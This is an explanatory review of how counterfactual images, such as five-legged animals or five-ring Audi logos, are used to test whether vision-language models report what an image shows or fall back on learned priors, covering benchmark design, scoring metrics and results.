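# Counterfactual-image tests of vision-language models: do they report what the image shows or what is usually true?

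## What can an image that contradicts common knowledge reveal about a model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A counterfactual image is a picture that someone has edited or generated so that a visible property contradicts what is usually true of the thing shown, such as a blue strawberry or a chessboard with an extra row. Showing a VLM this kind of image can test whether its answer comes from the picture or from something it had already learned.

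Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, used an image generator to draw side views of well-known animals and then add one leg to each. They kept only pictures in which the extra leg was clearly visible and asked five leading models of the time, "How many legs does this animal have?" The right answer for a dog with an added leg is 5, but the models got nearly all such pictures wrong, typically by answering 4.

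Newer models still make this mistake, though apparently less often. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed a five-legged wolf from the same benchmark to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It answered that the wolf had four legs in all ten runs, and its written reasoning described "a normal walking dog/canine". Four commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave the same answer in 18 of 21 runs. The wolf is a hand-picked hard case. Qwen3.8-27B answered about 75% of 128 questions from that benchmark correctly.

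### How a VLM gets from a picture to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. The vision encoder, a neural network, divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers describing its contents. The connector, usually a much smaller network, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted patches, called image tokens, in one sequence with the words of the question. It writes its answer piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece given everything before it.

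The number of image tokens limits how much visual detail a model receives. Qwen3.8-27B encoded the wolf picture as 84 image tokens, 36 of which covered the legs. When Zhang and colleagues modified the model to encode the same picture as 2,124 tokens, it counted five legs in all five runs, so a lack of visual detail caused part of that particular error.

The other part of the explanation is the order in which the model is built. In the common design, late fusion, engineers first train the language model on text alone and attach the vision encoder afterwards. The language model is trained to predict the next word across a vast amount of writing, and it cannot do that well without learning that "four" is a likely word after "a dog has". Vo and colleagues point out that models can learn a good deal from text about how things look, such as the 50 stars on the US flag or the two legs of a chicken.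 A late-fusion model can therefore answer the question about dogs before it receives its first image. In the alternative design, early fusion, engineers mix text and images from the start of training, but the model can still learn the same facts from the text.

Stored knowledge can help a model describe an image. If a low wall hides a dog's legs, a model that knows dogs have four legs will describe the scene better than one that doesn't. That knowledge becomes a problem when the picture contradicts it.

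### Why an ordinary photograph cannot settle the matter

There are two routes to an answer about legs, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. A model can recognise the animal and recall how many legs it usually has, or it can find the visible legs and count them. They express the model's output as a mixture over such routes. Without the worked examples that their experiments add to the prompt, the formula is

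$$p(A \mid I, Q) = \sum_{s} p(A \mid I, Q, s)\; p(s \mid I, Q)$$

where *I* is the image, *Q* the question, *A* a possible answer and *s* a route.

Suppose the model has only these two routes, each works perfectly, and it takes the recall route with probability *w*. Both routes give 4 for an ordinary dog, so the probability of "4" is *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1, whatever the value of *w*. A model that never looks at the legs therefore scores 100%, the same as one that always counts them, and testing with more photographs of ordinary dogs won't distinguish the two.

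For the five-legged dog, recalling still gives 4 but counting gives 5. The probability of "4" is *w* and the probability of "5" is 1 − *w*, so we can measure *w* from the model's answers, which we couldn't do with the ordinary photograph.

This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that both routes work perfectly. A model that tries to count and misses a leg also answers 4, in which case the share of 4s overstates how often the model recalled the number. That seems to explain at least part of the wolf result. The same collection includes a car whose Audi logo has five rings instead of four. Qwen3.8-27B again answered four in all ten runs, but unlike with the wolf, it gave the same answer in all five runs with the finer view. In its written reasoning, the model named the brand first and then counted "1, 2, 3, 4". Written reasoning is not a reliable record of what happens inside a network,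 but here it looks a lot like the model recalled the number and wrote out a count to match. Errors that look identical can therefore have different causes, and a single wrong answer isn't enough to tell which cause applies.

Results on ordinary images can be badly misleading. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on pairs of ordinary and edited pictures. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, behind Google's much smaller open-weight model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. Anyone who chose a model for counting based on the ordinary score would have chosen badly. Another result also suggests that the ordinary score measures something other than counting. Counting gets harder as the number of objects grows, and for counts of two and above, the models' accuracy fell accordingly on edited pictures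 but not on ordinary ones.

### Where the wrong expectation comes from

The grounded answer is the one the image supports, which is 5 for the edited dog. The prior answer is the one that is usually true of the thing shown but wrong for this image, which is 4. A model that answers 3 or 7 has given neither and has probably miscounted. The distinction is useful only if the tester knows the prior answer in advance. *HoloCount* (2026), a counting benchmark, makes this explicit by starting from triples such as dog/legs/4, where the last entry is the answer to expect from a model that relies on stored knowledge.

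A language prior is an expectation learned from text, or from the statistics of questions and answers, that favours one answer before the model uses the image. For example, a model can learn from a driving manual that stop signs are octagonal. A visual prior is an expectation learned from images, such as the usual pose, layout or appearance of an object. People rarely write that a parked car normally has its roof on top, but a model can learn this from photographs. Wang and colleagues divide their tests the same way. They use leg counts, animal colours and the shapes of traffic signs to test knowledge about objects, and the direction an object faces or its position relative to another object to test expectations about how scenes look.

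A model could learn that dogs have four legs from either text or photographs. Alzahrani and colleagues tested which source was responsible by removing the subject's name from the question, so that "parrot" became "animal". Accuracy hardly changed, and neither did the share of answers that gave the usual count. They conclude that the knowledge must come from the vision side, which seems to go further than the experiment allows. The result does show that recognising the animal in the picture is enough to trigger the usual answer, but the language model could still have learned the number from text. Vo and colleagues lean towards text as the origin, partly because accuracy dropped by another 2 to 6 points when they printed the subject's name on the image. The terms "language prior" and "visual prior" describe where a model learned an expectation, which can differ from what triggers it.

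A model can also make errors by following a pattern within the image, without any stored knowledge about the subject. Vo and colleagues built grids of 6 by 6 up to 12 by 12 cells, filled with dots or tally marks. The number of marks per cell rose steadily from one at the edge to a maximum in the centre. In a single cell they broke the rule, for instance by removing a dot, and asked how many marks that cell contained. The researchers had invented the pattern, so a model could not have learned the answer from a textbook or photograph. The five models were right only 22% of the time, and 43% of all their answers matched what the surrounding cells implied. Since a model can follow the dominant pattern in an image instead of the marks in the cell, it is risky to attribute every "expected" wrong answer to memory.

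### The older problem of answering from the question alone

Researchers suspected that models answer questions without using the image even before today's VLMs existed. Around 2015, they began to train neural networks for visual question answering on VQA, a large dataset of photographs with questions and human answers. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) described how much a network could get right from the questions alone. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was right 87% of the time, because the people who wrote the questions could see the picture and mostly asked about things in it. A network that received only the question reached 48% accuracy, compared with 60% for the best network that also received the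 image.

One remedy for networks that ignore the image was to pair the pictures. For each question, paid workers looked through 24 similar photographs for one in which the same question had a different answer. A network that ignores the image gives the same answer for both pictures, so it must get at least one wrong. This worked reasonably well, and the best network's accuracy dropped to 54%. But for 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable second photograph. A typical failure was "What color is the banana?", because hardly any of the available photographs showed a banana that wasn't yellow. Ordinary photographs rarely show exceptions to what is usually true, and detailed editing of real photographs was not practical at the time. Image generators have since made it practical to create pictures of such exceptions.

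*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP, short for visual question answering under changing priors, a dataset that left the photographs unchanged and re-sorted the questions. All questions with the same opening words and the same answer formed a group, and each whole group went into either the training set or the test set. As a result, "white" could be a common answer to "What color is the...?" in training while "black" was the most common one in the test. The researchers also made sure that the training set contained nearly all the words a network would need for the test, so unfamiliar vocabulary was unlikely to explain many wrong answers.

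When the test's answer statistics no longer matched the training data's, a network that saw only the question fell from 48% to 20%, as the test's design guaranteed. More damagingly, the winner of the 2016 VQA competition fell almost as far, from 61% to 34%, even though it had the image. More than two fifths of its original score had depended on the test and training data having the same answer statistics.

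Those networks are now outdated. They learned from one dataset and chose their answers from a fixed list of a few thousand at most. Researchers could also easily manipulate the networks' learned biases because they controlled the training data. Nobody outside the company that built a commercial VLM can re-sort its training data, so testers change the image instead.

Models can still answer many benchmark questions without seeing the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the question text scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university-level subjects. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro scored between 58% and 64% on three video benchmarks without seeing any video. However, the reason is often different from the one in 2016. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025)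 describes training a language model on a benchmark's questions, without images or video, so that it would learn any statistical quirks in them. This raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates. The model learned little from the MMMU questions, but GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones without the image. GPT-4o plausibly relied on knowledge of the subject, and re-sorting the questions would not prevent that.

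Careful question writing can largely prevent models from answering without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which removing the image lowers models' scores by 34 to 61 points, even on the easiest type of question. But removing the image only shows whether a question can be answered without it. A model that can guess what a diagram contains may still read the diagram carefully when it has one. Testing what a model does when it has both the image and the relevant knowledge requires an image that contradicts that knowledge.

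### Counterfactual questions are a different test

Other research uses "counterfactual" for tests that change the question and leave the image alone. *What If the TV Was Off?* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) adds imagined conditions to questions about ordinary photographs. One photograph shows several cats, some on a television screen. The original question is how many cats are in the image, and the altered one is how many there would be if the TV was off. To answer the altered question correctly, a model has to see all the cats, work out which ones are on the screen, and subtract them.

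Models did badly on these questions too. In the group that needed this kind of indirect reasoning, ViperGPT, a system that answers by writing small programs, fell from 79% on the original questions to 30% on the altered ones. A wrong leg count for the five-legged dog means the model misreported the image, but a model that faithfully reports every cat it sees will still get the television question wrong.

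## How are these tests built and scored?

In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed models a picture of a violin with three strings instead of the usual four and asked how many it had. One model wrote that it was looking closely and then answered four. The researchers first had to choose a subject, make a picture, word the question and decide which answers to accept. Each choice affects what they can conclude from a wrong answer.

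### From a familiar subject to a finished question

The subject needs a property with one usual value that nearly everyone knows, such as the number of strings on a violin. The colour of apples is a riskier choice, because many apples are green. A sample item in *PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) pairs a picture of blue apples on a tree with the question of whether the apples are red. A model that ignored the picture and assumed the apples were green would correctly answer no.

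The tester then runs a sanity check, typically by asking the same question about the original image. A model that never learned how many strings a violin has can't fall back on that knowledge, so its answer about the counterfactual violin wouldn't tell us much about how it handles a conflict between knowledge and image. Vo and colleagues ran the check on 66 original images, and all five models they tested answered every question correctly. On an original image the usual answer is also the right one, so a model can pass by recalling that violins have four strings. Passing therefore shows that the model has this knowledge, but not that it can count the strings in an image.

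The counterfactual image should differ from the usual scene only in the chosen property. If the three-stringed violin is also blurry, nobody can tell which change caused a wrong answer. *Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) describes WHOOPS!, a benchmark of 500 odd scenes such as Albert Einstein holding a smartphone. To avoid this problem, its 30 designers went through around 25 versions of each picture, checked each version for unintended oddities, and showed the picture to three other people to make sure the intended oddity was clear. For *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), three graduate students reviewed every picture and decided by majority vote.

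The question must not give away the answer. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the questions, and one of its drafts was "What color is the green tiger in the image?" Five people reviewed the drafts to correct or remove such questions.

The tester also needs to write down the grounded answer and the prior answer before running any model. Otherwise it is tempting to look at a wrong answer afterwards and find a reason why the model might have expected it. Luo and colleagues express the requirement in probabilities. Let *Q* be the question and *I* the counterfactual image. In slightly simplified form, a good item satisfies

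$$P(a_{\text{prior}} \mid Q) \ge \delta_{\text{high}}, \qquad P(a_{\text{grounded}} \mid Q) \le \delta_{\text{low}},$$

$$P(a_{\text{prior}} \mid Q, I) \le \delta_{\text{low}}, \qquad P(a_{\text{grounded}} \mid Q, I) \ge \delta_{\text{high}}.$$

Someone who reads only the question should be nearly certain of the prior answer, and someone who also sees the image should be nearly certain of the grounded one. The researchers relied on human judgement to decide whether items met these conditions, but they also checked the first condition with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Without the images, it gave the prior answer to 92% of the questions and the grounded answer to none.

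### What each way of making the picture controls

Generating the whole picture from a written description works for almost any subject. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues required this method and excluded edited pictures. The disadvantage is that a tester can't generate an exactly matching ordinary picture of the same subject. Its pose, lighting and background will also differ, and any of those differences could contribute to a drop in accuracy.

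Generated pictures also tend to look like cartoons. To test whether this affected the results, Luo and colleagues remade the pictures for 45 of their items in a more realistic style. Four models scored the same or slightly worse on the realistic counterfactual pictures than on the originals, by 4.4 percentage points at most. With so few items, that difference is only a handful of answers, but there is no sign that the cartoon style had confused the models.

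Editing an existing image keeps most of the picture constant. For instance, the five-legged animals of Vo and colleagues stand in the same pose as their four-legged originals. Liu and colleagues repaired flawed pictures with a related technique, inpainting, in which a generator redraws one marked region and leaves the rest alone. People still have to inspect the result, because an editing tool may draw the new part too badly for anyone to count.

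Drawing images with code gives the most control. A program that draws a chessboard with an extra row places every line exactly, and the right answer follows from the program's settings. It can also produce dozens of versions that differ in a single number. Vo and colleagues drew their flags, game boards and optical illusions this way. However, the method works only for subjects that can be drawn with simple shapes, and the diagrams don't look much like photographs.

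Image generators also tend to draw what is usual, which makes the first two methods harder. When Vo and colleagues asked Google's Gemini-2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. The number of pictures that testers discard gives a rough idea of how common such failures are, although testers also discard pictures for other defects.

Lee and colleagues asked DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, for 12 pictures of each of 421 scenes. They kept 2,274 of the 5,052 pictures (45%) and found no usable picture for 119 scenes. For the remaining scenes, their published counts work out at nearly 11 usable pictures out of 12 for scenes about diet, but only about 5 for colour and 3 for weight. Lin and colleagues kept 4,698 of 18,000 candidates, though they also rejected some because of faulty questions. Luo and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to get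 one picture that matched the description.

This filtering may leave a benchmark with fewer of the hardest conflicts than its makers intended, because the subjects that a generator almost always draws in their usual form are the most likely to drop out, and they probably have the strongest priors. Other filtering lowers scores. Luo and colleagues tried out candidate items on VLMs and removed those that weren't challenging enough, so their results don't measure how often a model would fail on odd pictures in general.

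### How the wording changes the test

The most neutral format is an open question such as "How many legs does this animal have?" It mentions no number, so a model that answers 4 hasn't copied it from the question. Blind guesses are rarely right, and the tester can tell whether a wrong answer is the one that is usually true or a different mistake. The format only suits properties with short, definite answers. Luo and colleagues extended it beyond counting by asking for a single word and listing acceptable synonyms for each answer.

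Multiple choice also makes scoring easy, but the list of options creates problems. Lin and colleagues gave five options, A to E, and all eight models they tested chose E less often than an unbiased model would. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose E 37% less often than it should have, A 28% more often and C 31% more often. The scoring software may have exaggerated the preference for A, since it recorded an A whenever it found no letter in the reply, but that can't explain the preference for C. A model also can't give the prior answer unless the tester has included it among the options.

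Yes/no questions are the easiest to score, but the results are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues wrote two questions for each of 750 counterfactual images. For a car with square wheels, they asked "Does the car have square wheels?" and "Does the car have round wheels?" Asking both helps because a model that says yes to everything gets only half of them right. However, the second question mentions the usual shape of wheels. Vo and colleagues object that if a model answers yes, nobody knows how much the image and the wording each contributed. A model that saw the wheels badly would also give the same wrong answer as one that ignored them.

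The question with the expected answer "no" has to describe something the picture rules out. Not all of Liu and colleagues' sample items meet this requirement. For books in a swimming pool, that question is whether there is water in the pool. Square wheels can't be round, but a pool with books in it can also contain water, and a model that correctly reported the water would be marked wrong.

Leading questions don't fully explain why models answer with what is usually true. Vo and colleagues asked neutral, open questions about their own counterfactual images, and models averaged 17% accuracy. On yes/no questions that stated what is usually true, accuracy was 25%, while random guessing would give 50%.

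The effect of a hint can be hard to predict. In ViLP, the benchmark with the three-stringed violin, Luo and colleagues asked every question with and without a preceding statement of the usual fact, such as that violins have four strings. They expected the statement to mislead models, and it did lower the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open-weight model, on the counterfactual images from 41.5% to 35.3%. But it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56% to 66%. The researchers suspect that the statement helped GPT-4o identify which property the question was about.

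Letting a model reason in writing can also raise or lower its score. Lee and colleagues normally required only "True" or "False" as an answer. When they told models to think step by step, LLaVA-NeXT 72B's score on their final test rose from 59% to 73%, while the smaller OmniLMM 12B's fell from 81% to 51%. The smaller models often gave their answer before their reasoning, so the reasoning could not help them reach it.

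In one format, models complete a sentence about a picture, and they usually favor the word that matches the picture. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, used pictures from WHOOPS! and gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "The wolf is howling at the" for a wolf howling at the sun. They listed prior words ("moon", "night") and grounded words ("sun", "daylight") for each picture, and kept only items where the model preferred the prior word without the image. With the image, the prior word remained more probable in only 27% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 24% for Gemma3-12B.

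These numbers differ greatly from the leg-counting results, where nearly all answers were wrong, possibly because the sun is a large and obvious part of the scene, whereas a fifth leg is a detail among four similar ones. The method also slightly favours the image, because for each model the researchers took the prior word that was most probable without the image but the grounded word that was most probable with it. They compared only those two words, so a third word might have been more probable than either.

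### Turning answers into scores

Suppose a test has *N* pairs, each consisting of an original image and a counterfactual one, and the model answers one question about each image. For the counterfactual images, let *G* be the number of grounded answers, *B* the number of prior answers and *E* the number of other errors. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{G}{N}, \qquad \text{bias rate} = \frac{B}{N}, \qquad \text{other-error rate} = \frac{E}{N},$$

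and these add up to 1. The bias rate is a share of all answers. Researchers sometimes also report the share of wrong answers that match the prior, *B*/(*B* + *E*), which is larger whenever the model gets anything right. On the grids of dots and tally marks that Vo and colleagues used, the 43% of answers that followed the surrounding pattern made up 56% of the wrong ones.

When a model answers every yes/no question with yes or no, each wrong answer counts as reporting what is usually true. The bias rate is then 1 minus the accuracy and adds no information.

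The original images come in through two further scores. Let *o*ᵢ be 1 if the model is right about the original image in pair *i* and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c*ᵢ be the same for the counterfactual image. Then

$$\text{paired accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i c_i, \qquad \text{conditional accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i o_i c_i}{\sum_i o_i}.$$

Paired accuracy is the share of all pairs in which the model gets both images right, so a model that always gives the usual answer scores zero. Conditional accuracy is the model's success rate on only the pairs where it passed the sanity check.

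Here is an invented example with 100 pairs of violins. The originals have four strings and the counterfactual ones have five.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the original | 98 | 60 |
| Counterfactual: answered 5 (grounded) | 40 | 40 |
| Counterfactual: answered 4 (prior) | 55 | 15 |
| Counterfactual: answered something else | 5 | 45 |
| Right about both images in the pair | 39 | 32 |
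| Conditional accuracy | 39/98 = 40% | 32/60 = 53% |

Both models have an accuracy of 40%, but Model A's bias rate is 55% and Model B's is 15%. Model A is nearly always right when the image shows the usual number of strings. When the image shows a different number, nearly all of its errors are the usual answer, which suggests that it often recalls the number. Model B's errors are scattered, and it also fails on many ordinary violins, so it probably has trouble counting strings in general.

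Model A got 98 of the original pictures right. If it was also counting the strings in the counterfactual pictures, it overlooked the fifth string in 55 of them, which is plausible only if the added string is harder to see than the others. That is quite possible in an edited picture. A matched control, an image that requires the same visual judgement but doesn't evoke the prior, would help test this. Five parallel wires on a plain board might work. If Model A counted the wires correctly, poor counting would be a much less likely explanation for its errors on the violins.

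The conditional accuracies are also hard to compare between models. Model B's 53% is higher than Model A's 40%, but it covers only the 60 pairs whose originals Model B got right, which may well be the easier pictures. A fair comparison would use only the pairs whose originals both models got right.

### How later designs tried to isolate the cause

The tests from 2023 mixed several abilities. The main task in WHOOPS! was to explain what was strange about a picture. People judged 95% of human explanations acceptable, compared with 33% for the best automatic system. That system used one program to describe the picture and GPT-3, a text-only model, to explain what was strange about it from the description. When Bitton-Guetta and colleagues gave GPT-3 a description written by a person, it reached 68%. Bad descriptions were therefore a large part of the problem, but GPT-3 still failed on about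 a third of the pictures even with human descriptions.

WHOOPS! also had 3,374 ordinary questions about the pictures. The researchers had removed around 30% of the original questions because a text-only model could answer them. The best VLM scored 57% on the rest, by a measure that accepts paraphrased answers.

*ROME* (2023) was larger, with 1,563 images and 10,941 image-question pairs. According to Lee and colleagues, models shown a red banana next to a yellow apple often agreed that the banana was yellow. They also note that models tested on ROME were better at recognising objects than at commonsense knowledge. The scores on both benchmarks are out of date because the models tested are several generations old.

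Lee and colleagues argued that a wrong answer to such a question has too many possible causes, and they designed VLind-Bench to rule them out one at a time. Their example is a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. At each stage, the model judges one true and one false statement and must get both right, so a model that always answers "True" scores zero.

- **Commonsense knowledge.** The model sees the ordinary statue and judges by common sense whether it holds a torch or a sword. If the model doesn't know about the torch, getting the sword right later could be luck.
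- **Visual perception.** The model sees the counterfactual image and judges whether it contains the Statue of Liberty and whether it contains an umbrella. If the model can't recognise the statue, a later error may have nothing to do with its knowledge of statues.
- **Commonsense bias.** The model sees the counterfactual image together with a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword. The instructions are to forget common sense and follow the sentence. A model that still insists on the torch is unwilling to contradict common sense even in writing, so its problem isn't specific to images.
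- **Language prior.** The sentence disappears, and the model has to judge from the image alone.

The commonsense-bias test counts only for items where the model has passed the knowledge test, and the final test counts only where it has passed everything before. The score for a stage is the share of the remaining items that the model gets right:

$$S_T = \frac{\text{items passed at stage } T}{\text{items that passed all the stages required for } T}.$$

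This is conditional accuracy with a longer sanity check, and its scores can differ considerably from plain accuracy. Two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B, had almost the same plain accuracy on the final test (20.9% and 21.0%), but their conditional scores were 42.0% and 14.6%. The conditional scores cover a different, small set of items for each model. Judging by the earlier pass rates, LLaVA reached the final test on at most about a quarter of the items, and InstructBLIP on at most about a sixth.

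The stages also leave a gap, because the perception test in the published example covers the statue but not the sword. Suppose a model recognises the statue but can't make out what is in its hand. It passes the perception test, passes the commonsense-bias test by reading the sentence, and fails the final test. The benchmark then attributes the failure to a language prior, even though the model couldn't make out the sword.

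Some errors on scenes about weight may come from pictures that are hard to read, since a picture can only show weight indirectly, for instance by which side of a scale goes down. GPT-4o scored 89.8% on the final test overall but only 61% on weight, and OmniLMM scored 81.4% overall and zero on weight. Weight is also the topic where DALL-E 3 produced the fewest usable pictures. The researchers also used GPT-4o to look for faulty items in the knowledge and perception tests and re-examined only those it got wrong, which may have given it a small advantage.

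Luo and colleagues controlled for other causes by keeping the question fixed and changing the image. ViLP has 300 questions with three images each. One image shows the usual thing, so a model can answer from the text alone. The other two show different exceptions. When the question is about the shape of a football, the usual answer is a sphere and one exception is a torus (a ring doughnut shape). A model that always gives the usual answer gets one image in three right. With two exceptions, a model also can't succeed just by avoiding the usual answer, because it has to identify which exception the image shows.

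People scored 98% on the exceptions. When the usual fact was stated before the question, the best model, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet, scored 70%. GPT-4o scored 66% on the exceptions and 91% on the usual images, so it could handle the format. Both models date from 2024.

ContraSense, the benchmark of Lin and colleagues, covers a wider range of oddities, including purple lions and floating pianos. It has six questions per picture, on matters such as colour, number and position. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question *j* about picture *i* correctly and 0 otherwise. The main score, Contra-Acc, is

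$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{1\le j\le 6}\, p_{ij},$$

so a picture counts only if the model gets all six questions right. People scored 96%. GPT-4.1, the best of the eight models, scored 60% and had 86% on a comparison set of ordinary pictures. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the results are recent by the standards of these benchmarks but don't cover current systems.

Many questions about a strange picture have ordinary answers. If a purple lion is standing next to a chair, the number of chairs is still unsurprising. Lin and colleagues therefore also selected a smaller set of questions whose answers violate expectations. GPT-4.1 got 45% of these right.

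The comparison with ordinary pictures also has a weakness. When the researchers replaced all the images with random noise, models still averaged more than 95% accuracy on one type of question about the ordinary pictures. The corresponding questions about the counterfactual pictures were much harder to guess. Some of the drop from 86% to 60% may therefore come from losing questions that models could answer without seeing the picture. The ordinary pictures also show different scenes from the counterfactual ones, so they can't serve as the originals for paired accuracy.

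GPT-4o was evaluated on four of these tests, so its scores can be used to compare them. Its score on the PhD images comes from Vo and colleagues.

| Test | Source | Size | What the model has to get right | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD, counterfactual part | Liu and colleagues | 750 images | Yes/no questions | 81% |
| VLind-Bench, final test | Lee and colleagues | 2,274 counterfactual images | Both statements in a true/false pair | 89% |
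| ViLP, exceptions | Luo and colleagues | 600 images | A one-word open answer | 66% |
| ContraSense | Lin and colleagues | 4,698 items | All six multiple-choice questions | 52% |

The same 2024 model scores anywhere from 52% to 89% across these tests, partly because some are easier to guess correctly. Blind guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right and a quarter of the true/false pairs, but it gets all six ContraSense questions right for only about one picture in 15,600. VLind-Bench prompts also include an instruction to forget common sense, while the neutral questions of Vo and colleagues do not. Comparing one model's VLind-Bench score with another's ContraSense score is therefore not a sound way to rank them.

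## Do models count correctly when a familiar object has a part too many or too few?

Vo and colleagues built their benchmark, VLMBias, mostly out of counting questions. The five-legged animals belong to one of its seven domains.

VLMBias has 464 different pictures, each in three sizes (384, 768 and 1,152 pixels along the longer side), for a total of 1,392 images. In six of its seven domains, the model has to count something, and the correct count always differs from the expected one. The seventh has yes/no questions about optical illusions, half of which are unaltered. The accuracies and bias rates below are averages over five models.

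| Domain | What the researchers changed | Images | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added one leg | 273 | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos on cars and shoes | Changed the number of rings, stripes or similar elements | 207 | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| National flags | Added or removed one star or stripe | 120 | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) pieces | Removed or replaced one piece | 144 | 26.25% | 67.92% |
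| Game boards | Added or removed one row or column | 84 | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Reversed the right answer in half of the figures | 396 | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | Broke the pattern in one cell | 168 | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average of the seven domains | | 1,392 | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The researchers asked two counting questions about each picture. For an animal, these were "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." They avoided names that might suggest the usual answer, so they called Nike's swooshes "stylized curves". They tested five models from 2025. Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet-3.7 answered directly.

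Every model got 100% on the original pictures, but the average on VLMBias was 17.05%. That average overstates how well the models count, because it gives each domain equal weight and the illusions contribute 7.3 of the 17 points. The illusion questions are yes/no, so a model that guesses gets about half of them right. On the six counting domains, the models averaged 11.4%, with a bias rate of 80.1%.

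These errors are also very stable. Vo and colleagues ran the whole test five times with o4-mini and Sonnet-3.7. On average, o4-mini gave its most frequent answer to a question in 91% of the runs and Sonnet-3.7 in 95%. Even if one right answer in five runs counts as solving a question, o4-mini solved only 30% of the questions and Sonnet-3.7 only 23%. When asked how confident they were, o4-mini reported 85% on average and Sonnet-3.7 reported 98%.

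### Where the models did better and worse

Gemini-2.5 Pro and Sonnet-3.7 gave the usual number of legs for every animal. GPT-4.1 did best, with 9.5% of its answers correct. The models did slightly worse on the 23 three-legged birds (1.0%) than on the 68 five-legged mammals (2.5%), possibly because birds' legs are thinner.

The other domains show larger differences of this kind. Accuracy was 17.6% for logos on shoes but 0.4% for logos on cars, where the badge takes up a small part of the photograph. On flags, the models correctly answered 11.8% of the questions about stars, which are spaced apart, and 4.5% of those about stripes, which touch each other.

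Vo and colleagues attribute these differences to how easy the changed part is to see. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models just recall the number, because a model that always did so would get the shoes wrong as often as the cars. The models may use the picture when the change is large and clear enough, although they may also have learned the car badges better than the shoe logos.

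The results for chess pieces are harder to explain by poor vision or poor counting. A full chessboard has 32 pieces, and although some questions were about only one type, such as the knights, counting pieces should generally be harder than counting five legs. Yet the models did better on chess pieces than on any other familiar subject. The three reasoning models scored between 27% and 44%, and the other two about 9%. The layout may help, because the pieces stand on separate squares in a clean diagram and a model can count them one by one.

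On the game boards, the models had to count rows and columns, or lines for Go and xiangqi. None of them answered any Sudoku or Go question correctly. A standard Go board has 19 lines in each direction, so 19 is a sensible guess for a model that can't count that many thin lines, and the same guess would pass the sanity check. The boards are readable, though, since Molmo-7B-D, a small open-weight model whose training included locating objects, scored 61% on them.

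### Noticing a difference without counting it

Vo and colleagues also asked a yes/no question about each picture, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" A model might detect that an animal is abnormal even if it can't count correctly. All five models scored 100% on the original pictures but averaged 25.11% on the counterfactual ones, ranging from 20.6% for Gemini-2.5 Pro to 29.6% for o4-mini.

The researchers take this to confirm that the models can't distinguish the altered pictures from the originals. But the right answer was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered picture, so a model that generally tends to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern without any knowledge of animals.

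Showing both pictures at once didn't help either. The researchers put the original animal next to its altered version and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly said no for only 11.8% of the pairs, although a model could in principle answer by comparing the pictures, without knowing how many legs a puma has. Again, though, every pair had the same right answer. The test needed some pairs with equal numbers of legs to show whether the models were comparing the pictures.

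### How well people do

People can see the added legs if they have enough time. Vo and colleagues recruited 78 participants and randomly assigned each to a viewing time of 0.2, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. Participants read the question, saw the animal for the assigned time, and then chose an answer from a list with no time limit. Each answered five questions about original pictures and five about counterfactual ones.

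| Viewing time | Participants | Right on original pictures | Right on counterfactual pictures | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 93.33% | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 16 | 98.75% | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 28 | 97.86% | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 16 | 100.00% | 93.75% | 5.00% |

Even the people who had only a fifth of a second scored far above the models' 2.12%. But more than two thirds of their wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. People seem to fall back on what they know when they haven't seen enough. If models do something similar, a high bias rate could partly reflect weak perception.

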